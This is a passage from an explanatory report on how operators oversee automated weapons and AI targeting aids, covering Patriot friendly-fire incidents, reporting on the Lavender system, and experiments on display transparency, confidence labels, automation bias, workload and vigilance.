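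On 2 April the system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery's superiors had only ordered it to ready its launchers. But the battery was in automatic mode, so its missiles launched once they were ready. A console that displayed "launchers will fire when ready" beside the control for readying the launchers might have stopped the crew.

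False tracks were a familiar problem. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.? (2004)* quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a battery, as saying that operators saw targets labelled as incoming ballistic missiles that were really friendly aircraft or didn't exist. An operator who sees these regularly has to decide each time, with no help from the icon, whether to believe the screen.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded in its summary that the systems had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The board also criticised the equipment used to tell friend from foe and the failure to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors on the battlefield. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the underlying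 problem was "not exactly a surprise".

The board also noted how crowded the sky was. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If a classifier had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms, and about four in five of its missile warnings would have been wrong. Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, in which an operator could more safely trust a missile symbol. With the same classifier accuracy, a warning is much less reliable when nearly everything in the air is friendly, and the console should make that clear.

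Patriot crews did worse than Rogers on nearly every dimension. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a quarter of the time he had and little understanding of the wider situation. They also couldn't see which criteria the aircraft had met, or predict that a friendly jet would meet them. In the F/A-18 case, if Scharre's account is right, the crew didn't have effective influence over the launch either, because they didn't realise what would trigger it.

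### John Hawley on training and vigilance

After these incidents, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked for a study of human performance to accompany the official investigation, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, worked on the study and later set out its lessons in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

One of his main criticisms concerns what he calls undisciplined automation. Engineers automated the functions they could and left the rest to the crew, without working out whether people could do what remained. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Operators were the remaining safeguard and were supposed to notice these mistakes, but crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

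Hawley also criticised training that consisted largely of rote drills. A drill teaches an operator which buttons to press when a missile appears, and she can become very fast without learning when an apparent missile might be an aircraft. A 2003 Army briefing supports his criticism. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the briefing said that Patriot's control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

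The general described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic, and wanted to know how to keep crews vigilant. Hawley doubted that training crews or urging them to stay alert would work, because people are poor at watching for rare events. If he is right, a buyer can't count on an operator to stay alert for a whole shift and catch a classifier's mistakes. The buyer should reduce the number of mistakes the operator has to catch, or give her regular work with the tracks so that she already understands the situation when an alarm comes.

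Hawley's diagnosis is persuasive because he knew both the equipment and the crews, and because the Defense Science Board and the Army briefing broadly agree with it. But his remedy is expensive because crews need long practice with unusual and misleading tracks, and armies that buy automation often expect to save on training. The air base could start by scoring operators in exercises on the shots they rightly withhold as well as those they take.

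### AI systems that help choose targets

The evidence about AI targeting aids in recent wars is much weaker. Most of it comes from unnamed officers who spoke to journalists and from statements by armed forces that had reason to defend themselves.

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One of them said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was male.

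The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It told the Guardian that the system was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could lawfully attack. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

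Nobody can settle this dispute from the published statements, because neither side released anything like the Aegis tapes. Records of what each analyst opened, how long they spent on it, and how often they rejected a name would show whether the examinations were independent. The two sides also disagree about what the software was. If a database ranks people or leaves some out, it influences analysts even if its owner doesn't call that a recommendation.

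If the officers' account is accurate, the design failed in a different way from the one on the Vincennes. Rogers had little time because an aircraft was approaching. The analysts checking Lavender's list had no such deadline, so commanders or managers chose the 20 seconds per name. At that speed, one analyst could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the list would include about 3,700 people whom the system had marked wrongly, and checking that a target is male would clear few of the men among them. More time would help only if the analyst had evidence that Lavender hadn't already used.

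American officials have spoken more openly about their own system, though only in general terms. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that computer vision had helped find targets for air strikes in the Middle East, and that people checked its suggestions at every step. She also said that in an exercise, software that recommended the order of attack and the choice of weapon had often done worse than people. Her admission makes her account more credible, but she gave no figures for how often the people checking had rejected a target.

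Microsoft, one of Israel's suppliers, said in May 2025 that its review had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud and AI services to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. In September, after further reporting by the Guardian about mass surveillance, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. A supplier can check contracts and accounts, but it can't see analysts' screens, which a human factors investigator would need to examine.

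### The cases nobody investigates

Inquiries don't cover the occasions when a crew correctly leaves an airliner alone. According to the US Department of Defense report, there were more than 1,000 commercial flights a week in the Gulf area, and Aegis ships must have tracked many of them on the same displays without incident. The inquiry doesn't show how many of their crews misread an altitude without consequence.

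Even for Patriot, the failure rate depends on what people count. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of engagements, which matches two aircraft out of 11 targets if, as Fox News reported, Patriots shot down nine missiles. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* gives three out of 12, or 25 per cent, apparently because it includes the fighter that attacked the radar. Two losses in 41,000 coalition flights is a rate of about one in 20,000. The rates per engagement are the right ones for judging how far to trust a decision to fire, while the rate per flight is better for estimating the risk to a pilot.

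Hindsight also distorts the evidence, because anyone who knows that Flight 655 was an airliner will find the clues more striking than Rogers could have. Fogarty listed 16 reasons for the decision to fire, and several were true. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield that fighters used, was flying towards the ship, and hadn't answered warnings. Crowe pointed out that an attacker might well fly in a civilian corridor to confuse its target.

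Memory is no more reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe's first public account described the aircraft as diving and outside its corridor. The tapes showed that he was wrong on both points, but they didn't record what the captain and his two closest advisers did at their own consoles. Screen recordings therefore need to cover the people in charge as well as the operators.

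Officers disagreed in the official report about whether a better display would have saved the Airbus, and the question is still open. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought the altitude alone was unlikely to have settled the matter, given everything else Rogers believed and how little time he had left.

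The closest comparison is the USS Sides, which was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain decided that the aircraft was no threat, and some of his crew took it for a civilian flight. But the Sides wasn't fighting gunboats, and the aircraft wasn't flying towards it, so the different outcome can't be attributed to the display. To isolate the display's effect, researchers would have to replay the recorded flight to crews who don't recognise it, distract them with simulated gunboats, and show an altitude trend to only half the crews.

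## Experiments on what the display should show

The most common advice to designers of military AI is to make the system transparent. The display that the US Navy tested after the Vincennes accident followed this advice, but it changed so much at once that the testers couldn't tell which part helped. Other researchers have since added one kind of information at a time and counted how often people accept the system's correct recommendations and reject its wrong ones.

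### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues published in 2014. An agent here is a robot or software that can plan or act by itself. The model has three levels of information, one for each part of situation awareness, from seeing what is happening to predicting what comes next. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and plan; level 2 covers its reasons and the constraints it considered; and level 3 covers its predictions. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) also includes uncertainty in level 3, because predictions depend on things that nobody knows precisely.

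The table shows one recommendation at each level. Most of the wording follows an experiment described in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Hawk is an aircraft and Panther is a ground vehicle. The plan in the first row was invented to match the rest.

| Level | What the display adds | Example |
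|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan | Send Hawk and Panther to search for the man. |
| 2 | Reasons | No aircraft is faster than Hawk. Panther can avoid pedestrians. Both search well in poor visibility. |
| 3 | Prediction | Hawk should get there first. Panther will make good time on the base road. |
| 3 | Uncertainty | The search could take any length of time. The plan assumes a short one. |

In the experiment, the text for the last three rows was 59 words long. Reading it at an ordinary speed of four words a second takes about 15 seconds, nearly twice the countdown at the air base. Chen and colleagues suggested that a person short of time may need only the plan and its predicted outcome, but Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested this.

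### Choosing between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test of the model. College students played the operator of a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, they read a few intelligence messages, and then an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Each student did eight missions with the plans alone, eight with the agent's reasons added, and eight with reasons, predictions and uncertainty. The display gave the reasons in a text box and a pie-shaped chart. It showed uncertainty with see-through wedges and icons, and with text, such as a warning that fog might affect speed.

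In three of the eight missions, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. A student could therefore catch the mistake by comparing the plan with the messages. Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and the improvement at each step, and the first row below is calculated from those figures.

| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Wrong plans accepted | d′ |
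|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 45% | 0.8 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 33% | 1.6 |
| Plan, reasons, predictions and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 19% | 2.1 |

The last column is a standard measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong:

d′ = z(share of right plans accepted) − z(share of wrong plans accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A person who accepts wrong plans as often as right ones scores zero, however many she accepts. These values are rough because they come from group averages, but they rise at each step, so the students didn't simply become more willing to agree.

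A student who accepted every recommendation would have been right in five missions out of eight. When the display showed only the plan, the students averaged about five and a half, so their judgement added very little. With the fullest display they averaged nearly seven, though they still accepted about one wrong plan in five.

Adding the reasons raised both rates by similar amounts. The last step raised correct acceptances by only two percentage points but correct rejections by 14, and the second gain would matter most to a designer worried about friendly drones. Bhaskara credits the uncertainty information, but some of the gain may come from the predictions, which Chen and colleagues list as part of the same step. Neither response time nor workload increased measurably as the display showed more information.

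In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) added predictions and uncertainty to the display in separate steps. Their participants, again college students, defended a base by managing a team of vehicles. One display gave the plan and reasons, a second also gave predictions, and a third gave all of these plus uncertainty. According to Chen and colleagues, performance was again best with the fullest display and workload didn't rise, but this time the students took significantly longer to respond.

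In an early report of the experiment, correct acceptances were lowest when the display showed reasons alone and highest when it showed everything. As Bhaskara notes, the report gave no significance tests for this and no rate of correct rejections, so it couldn't confirm the most useful part of the earlier result. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, also warned that showing uncertainty might make people like and trust a system less. But an agent that is often wrong deserves less trust, so a display that makes its errors plain may be useful even if people like it less as a result.

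The extra time is a more serious problem for weapons. In 2014 Helldin and colleagues tested people who were identifying targets with an automated classifier, which is close to what the operator at the base does. Showing them the accuracy of the sensors and the uncertainty of the data helped them classify more targets correctly, but it also slowed them down and increased their workload.

### When more information made things worse

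Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy through a simulated town while an agent suggested route changes. One group saw only that the agent recommended a change. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw both the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour. People who saw the reason alone accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw no reason, but adding the age of the report cancelled the benefit.

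Chen and colleagues suspect that the age was ambiguous, since fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened and the display didn't help people decide which. This result raises doubts about labeling a track "F-14: one transponder reply, three minutes ago" as a remedy for what happened on the Vincennes, because a captain would still have to work out what three minutes means for an aircraft he is watching. A console could do this for him by fading an identification that no later reply has confirmed, but that design would need its own test.

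In a second convoy experiment, people could see information about both routes, and the agent's reasons no longer helped them much. The reasons seemed to hurt people who had scored high on a questionnaire about complacency. People with good information of their own have less to gain from the agent's reasons, and some may rely on those reasons instead of checking the information themselves.

Predictions had mixed effects too. Selkowitz and colleagues studied a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They paused the simulation periodically to ask people what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. People understood the robot's reasons and forecast its future state better when the display included predictions, but also showing uncertainty brought no further improvement. In a route-planning task by Wright and colleagues, people who saw predictions as well as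 reasons used more fuel than those who saw only reasons.

### What the reviews conclude

Bhaskara compared five research projects and concluded that showing an agent's reasons generally improves performance, but that adding further information does not reliably do so. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) summarises several later reviews as showing that transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without increasing time or workload.

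Rajabiyazdi combined the measured effects from ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still help in some jobs. The studies used different displays for different jobs, and the average can be close to zero if a display helps in one job and hinders in another. But designers can't cite the literature as proof that a new display will work merely because it is transparent.

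The kind of automation may explain some of the disagreement. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments on running an industrial plant. Transparency helped in the first two, where automation controlled single components, but not in the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays. A gun that finds, classifies and fires at a track is more like the third case.

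Professionals have taken part in a few experiments. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ships' navigators to interpret information from a system that steers to avoid collisions. The thesis that includes this work, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance but none on mental workload, and recommends showing operators how such systems reason.

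The US Army's aeromedical laboratory gave nearly the opposite advice in November 2025. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 qualified Army aviators on a set of four computer tasks. Software estimated each aviator's workload and could take over a task when the load became too high. The display showed the automation's state and rationale in some sessions and hid them in others. The aviators chose when to hand over a task in some sessions, and the software took it over in others.

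Transparent displays increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at monitoring the system. The aviators also understood and predicted the situation better when the display hid the automation's workings. The best combination was an opaque display with voluntary handovers. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the rationale by default and showing it on demand or in selected phases of flight.

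The aviators were sharing tasks with the automation, while Mercado's students were checking its advice for mistakes. Someone who has to judge a recommendation needs the reasons for it more than someone who only needs to know which tasks are their own. Even so, the Army result is a strong reason for caution when designing a busy console.

### Accepting more advice, or judging it better

A display can improve a team's score just by making people agree with the agent more often. If the agent is right three times in four, someone who often rejects correct advice will score higher by accepting all of it. At the base, an operator who did this would also fire at more friendly drones.

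*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites Australian evidence of this danger. In two sets of experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency helped people tell right advice from wrong, but mostly because they accepted more of the right advice. They improved less at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree overall. In 2021, Bhaskara and colleagues found that people with a more transparent display rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling it from the right.

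Mercado's students did better at rejecting wrong plans, perhaps because the display showed what the agent had taken into account. The agent's mistakes came from overlooking something in the messages, so the students could find the omission. If the console at the base shows that it labelled a track hostile because the track hasn't answered the transponder signal, an operator who knows that a patrol is due back with a dead transponder can see why the label may be wrong. If the console instead shows that the track's size and speed match an enemy drone, the explanation is true and persuasive, but it is equally true of the friendly drone. It will probably make her more confident without improving her accuracy.

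Explanations of how software works internally raise the same difficulty. In 2015 Zhou and Chen tested displays that showed how a machine-learning algorithm worked. Chen and colleagues report that these displays helped people monitor the software and made them more willing to accept its results, which is useful only when the results are right.

### Showing the machine's confidence

Confidence is an estimate of how likely the machine's advice is to be right. Unlike a reason, it doesn't indicate what might be wrong with the advice. The experts at the Berlin workshop wanted the machine to display its confidence, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a direct test of this.

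In that experiment, 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions. For each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. For half the missions, the display showed only how the aid weighed speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half, it also showed the aid's calculations, the weather and other conditions it had considered, and their predicted effects. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

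With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. The confidence label had no overall effect on any of these. But the students did pay attention to it. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of both its wrong and its right advice, took longer and found the work harder.

Showing "60 per cent" beside the word HOSTILE could do the same at the base. The operator would stop some mistaken shots and also let some enemy drones through.

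A confidence label may not help, because the recommendations an aid is less confident about can still be right more often than wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid makes 100 recommendations and 75 are right. It is highly confident about 60, of which 51 are right, and somewhat confident about 40, of which 24 are right. A person who accepts everything is right 75 times. If she rejects the 40 less confident recommendations, she avoids 16 mistakes but also rejects 24 good recommendations, so she is right only 67 times.

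If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, rejecting low-confidence advice pays only when more than half of it is wrong. If accepting wrong advice is *r* times as bad as rejecting right advice, the threshold is:

chance of being wrong > 1 / (1 + *r*)

For instance, when shooting down a friendly drone is four times as bad as letting an enemy drone through, the operator should stop any shot with more than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. She can't work that out during a countdown. The commander would have to choose *r* beforehand, and the console could then mark the tracks above the threshold.

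A low-confidence label is better used as a signal to check the recommendation. If the person in the example checked the 40 doubtful recommendations and caught half of the wrong ones without rejecting any right ones, she would be right 83 times. The Australian researchers thought low confidence might prompt students to check the aid's reasons, which would make the label most useful with the fuller display, but they found no such effect. For the label to help, people may need something specific to check, such as the flight schedule, and time to check it.

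Earlier experiments disagree about whether showing a system's confidence helps. McGuirl and Sarter found in 2006 that pilots deciding how to deal with ice on an aircraft were less likely to follow wrong advice when they could see the system's current confidence. But when confidence was low, many of the pilots always did the opposite of what the system advised, which was a mistake whenever the advice was correct. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether an image had more blue or orange dots, and found no benefit from showing an aid's certainty as a rating, odds or a percentage. Alarms with three grades have done better than alarms that are only on or off. Three grades may be easier to act on than a percentage.

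### Scripted agents and student operators

The Mercado and Stowers experiments used a simulated agent because the researchers needed software they could quickly change to show more or less information. They decided in advance when the agent would be wrong. Scripting the agent is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a display, since every participant faces the same mistakes. It also removes some of the problems that make real learned models hard to control.

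The most important of these is that a model's explanation of its output may be false. In Mercado's experiment, the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, and any reason on the screen had gone into the plan. A deep network that labels a radar track doesn't produce a list of reasons, so engineers have to add a method that estimates which features affected the label. The estimate may be wrong, and it may change when they retrain the network. An operator who checks a false reason against the flight schedule may accept a wrong label or reject a correct one, and the experiments with scripted agents can't show how often this would happen.

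Scripted agents are also wrong unusually often. Mercado's agent was wrong 37.5 per cent of the time and the Australian aid 25 per cent, partly because the researchers needed enough mistakes to analyse. A person using a classifier that is wrong once in 50 tracks would have to judge about 150 tracks to see as many mistakes as Mercado's students saw in eight missions.

People may examine the reasons less closely when they expect few mistakes. In a 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues told participants how reliable an aid was before each set of missions. A more transparent display helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the aid was less reliable, but they still tended to accept wrong advice from an aid they knew was highly reliable. The researchers suggested that people hadn't examined the information closely enough. If the classifier is good, the operator at the base could therefore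 seldom read the reasons on her display.

Using students is also a limitation, though their inexperience could affect the results in either direction. An air defence officer may recognise a familiar pattern and need less explanation, or may know enough to see that an explanation is nonsense. Students in a laboratory also have no career or lives at stake, and nobody questions them afterwards when they reject advice. The two experiments with professionals don't show whether using students changed the results, because their tasks differed as well as their participants.

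### The guideline that the results support

These results don't support a guideline as broad as "Make the system transparent." There is fairly good evidence for showing an agent's reasons to people who must accept or reject its advice, although it comes mostly from students and scripted agents. The evidence for adding predictions and uncertainty is weaker, and the direct test of a confidence label found no overall gain. On the console at the base, "No transponder reply. Patrol due from north 21:40" would probably help more than a percentage or a paragraph about the classifier, because the operator can act on it by calling the tower.

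A guideline consistent with the experiments would read: "The display should show the recommendation and the main reasons for it. The user should be able to check those reasons against information the system lacks, and they should be short enough to use in the time available. The display should add predictions, uncertainty or confidence only if trials with the intended users and the actual model show that people then reject more wrong advice, without rejecting too much right advice or taking too long."

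## Experiments on over-reliance, time pressure and workload

An operator may not read the reasons on her display, even if they are good, because she trusts the label, has run out of time or is busy with another track. The usual advice to designers is therefore to calibrate her trust, leave her enough time and limit her workload. Designers also need to know how often people follow a system's wrong advice, how many weapons one person can manage, and whether these remedies work.

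### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries a task much like the one at the air base. Respondents saw a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They learned which features to look for, such as the shape of the wing tips and tail, and did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten test rounds, they had ten or seven seconds to decide, and some features were partly or completely hidden.

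After most answers, respondents got advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained, and the advice was right or wrong at random. Combining these three factors gave eight conditions, and in a ninth, respondents got no advice.

Respondents changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with a short quiz and questions about coding, AI products and news. Those who knew the least switched about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a modest background and 16 per cent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate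 how much they understand.

If the curve is right, an hour's introduction to AI could make an operator more willing to follow the label HOSTILE than no introduction would. But the researchers didn't teach anyone about AI, so some other difference between respondents may explain the pattern. There is also little data at the top of the scale, since only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly.

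A bigger difficulty is that the curve shows how often people switched, but not how often they were wrong to. In the practice rounds, respondents identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The pattern of switching looks more like good sense than bias, since people who got every practice round right switched after 18 per cent of the AI's recommendations, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

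### The same task at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 earlier respondents aged 25 or under who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.

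Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3 per cent of the time (about one wrong label in 12) and civilians 18.2 per cent.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in one sense it is, because tested equipment usually deserves more trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to what they had been told about the adviser rather than to how well it had performed.

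Kahn and colleagues report that both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make needless distrust a bigger problem than over-reliance. That figure is doubtful because it should cover only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, yet the reported totals are close to the expected number of trials with AI advice of any kind. Four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so 702 civilians doing five easier rounds each would produce about 1,560 such trials, and the reported total is 1,592. For the cadets, the expected number is 524 and the reported total is 516. If the count includes trials in which the AI agreed with a correct answer, a person who sensibly kept that answer would appear to have rejected good advice.

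Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that military training caused the cadets' better results. The cadets were also much better at the task in practice, with 77 per cent correct against the civilians' 52 per cent, and they took part in 2025, three years after the civilians. The adjustment for practice scores deals with only some of these differences.

### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles

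In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in a single strike. If an enemy missile launcher appeared partway through, someone would have to decide quickly which Tomahawk to send.

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should rank the missiles that an operator could redirect to a new target. Nobody did this job yet, so they trained 64 engineering students for an hour and a half. The students used a paper table that showed which missiles could reach the new target and how long remained to redirect each one. In one of two trials, each student also saw circles that ranked the options, with a solid black circle for the best fit. For half of the students, the black circle marked the wrong missile because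 the algorithm didn't account for a piece of intelligence that they had.

The ranking made students significantly faster, whether it was right or wrong. It didn't make them significantly more accurate overall, and they chose correctly less often when the ranking was wrong. The wrong ranking always came with extra intelligence to consider, so part of the drop may be because the problem was harder. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment on pilots dealing with ice that supports their suspicion more directly. When the computer's advice was wrong, people without an aid did better than people with one.

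Cummings and Guerlain removed the ranking from the next version of the design. The computer still searched for every missile with enough fuel and the right warhead, a task that would overwhelm a person with 128 missiles to check, and the operator chose among them. Dividing the work this way slows the decision but is sensible, because the search follows fixed rules, while the choice may depend on a report that another target will appear in an hour, which the algorithm can't take into account.

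### How many missiles one person can manage

The team then built a working console. Cummings describes a right-hand display with a map and a time bar showing when each missile would launch, hit its target or run out of fuel. The left-hand display held the retargeting table and messages. In a later test on a two-screen simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each managed 8, 12 or 16 missiles while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, situation awareness and three measures of performance were significantly worse.

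Twelve is therefore the usual estimate for the Tomahawk, but it doesn't apply to other weapons. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) explains that the Tomahawks flew and navigated by themselves, so the operator only had to manage the mission. The estimate was five for combat drones attacking air defences, which is a more demanding job, and even that depends on the pace of the mission. Operators performed well with any level of decision support when they had little to do, but worse when the workload rose.

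The Navy test also produced a more general guideline, that performance falls once a person is busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time. This may seem low, since it leaves nearly a third of her time free. But tasks arrive irregularly, so some come while she is still dealing with another. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and widely varying task times:

average wait = average task time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

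Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator at the base needs an average of four seconds for each track.

| Share of time busy | Tracks a minute | Average wait before she can start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 4 seconds |
| 70% | 10.5 | 9 seconds |
| 90% | 13.5 | 36 seconds |

At 70 per cent, the average wait is longer than the gun's eight-second countdown, so the countdown for many tracks would run out before she had looked at them. The 70 per cent guideline suits a missile that can keep flying for several minutes while she finishes another task. A weapon with a short countdown needs a much lower limit or a second operator.

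### What people do when time runs short

Time pressure makes people turn to automation more often. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 16 participants, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to match missiles to missions. In one scenario, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, and participants had to replan in the time left. The added time pressure doubled the odds that they would use the automated planner more often.

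Overall performance didn't change significantly. The planner's matches were always permissible, though rarely the best available, so relying on it was fairly safe, unlike relying on a classifier that may label a friendly drone as hostile. Several participants said they should have used the planner but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Designers who provide a shortcut for emergencies should therefore make sure operators have practised using it under time pressure.

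Horowitz and Kahn also found that people switched about three and a half percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both less time and hidden features, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase was due to the shorter time.

### Why a reliable system is hard to monitor

Experiments support John Hawley's doubt that Patriot crews could stay vigilant. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied vigilance for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing contacts on long patrols. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and press a key when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and their performance didn't recover during the remaining hour.

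In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people catch automation failures while doing other work. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught about 33 per cent of the missed faults when the software's reliability stayed constant, and about 82 per cent when it kept changing. People whose only job was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them, so the poor detection came from combining other work with an aid that seemed dependable.

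Lyell and Coiera reached a similar conclusion in a review that Kahn and colleagues quote. They found that people made significantly more errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate classifier gives its operator fewer chances to see it fail. If the gun's classifier labels five tracks a night and is wrong once in 50, she sees a mistake about every ten nights. If engineers improve it to one in 1,000, she sees one about every 200 nights, perhaps after her posting has ended. Until then, every check she makes confirms the label, so she gradually learns not to check.

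### Training on the system's failures

One remedy is to let operators experience the system's mistakes in training. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues tested this with 24 people running a simulated process plant, where an aid diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses during training checked more of the evidence before accepting a later diagnosis. Some people in the experiment still followed a wrong diagnosis, so the training reduced careless checking but did not eliminate it.

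Later work on similar aids helps to explain why. An aid's failure affected people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did, which is encouraging for trainers. But some people accepted wrong advice because they didn't check all the evidence. Others saw evidence against the advice and explained it away, or looked at it without taking it in. A console that records which screens an operator opened would identify only the people who hadn't looked.

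Training operators on a classifier's failures takes more simulator time, and someone has to collect realistic examples. Trainers can only prepare a crew for mistakes that testers have already found, such as the classifier confusing returning drones with enemy ones. Too many failures in training could also teach operators to distrust a classifier that is usually right.

### Judging first, and waiting

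Another proposal is to ask operators for their own judgement before showing them the machine's. All the respondents in the aircraft experiments gave their own judgement first, so those experiments can't show whether doing so helped. Testing this would require a second group who saw the machine's advice first.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ways of presenting AI advice, using about 200 people and a simulated AI that suggested healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants saw the advice and its explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. Taken together, these three designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing it at once. They helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't, and participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. An army that chose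 consoles based on crews' preferences could therefore end up with the design that does least to prevent mistakes.

An intelligence analyst has time for both remedies. A 30-second delay on each of 200 suggested targets would add 100 minutes to the job, which is worthwhile if it prevents even one mistaken strike. But the delay will only help if she has something to check while she waits, and a manager who expects all 200 by lunchtime will remove most of the benefit.

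A delay may have no effect at the gun. If a designer locks the Accept button for three seconds, the countdown keeps running and the gun still fires when it reaches zero. A useful delay would have to postpone firing, which would use up the time available for stopping a real attack. The operator also doesn't have time to record her own judgement first.

### Varying the degree of automation

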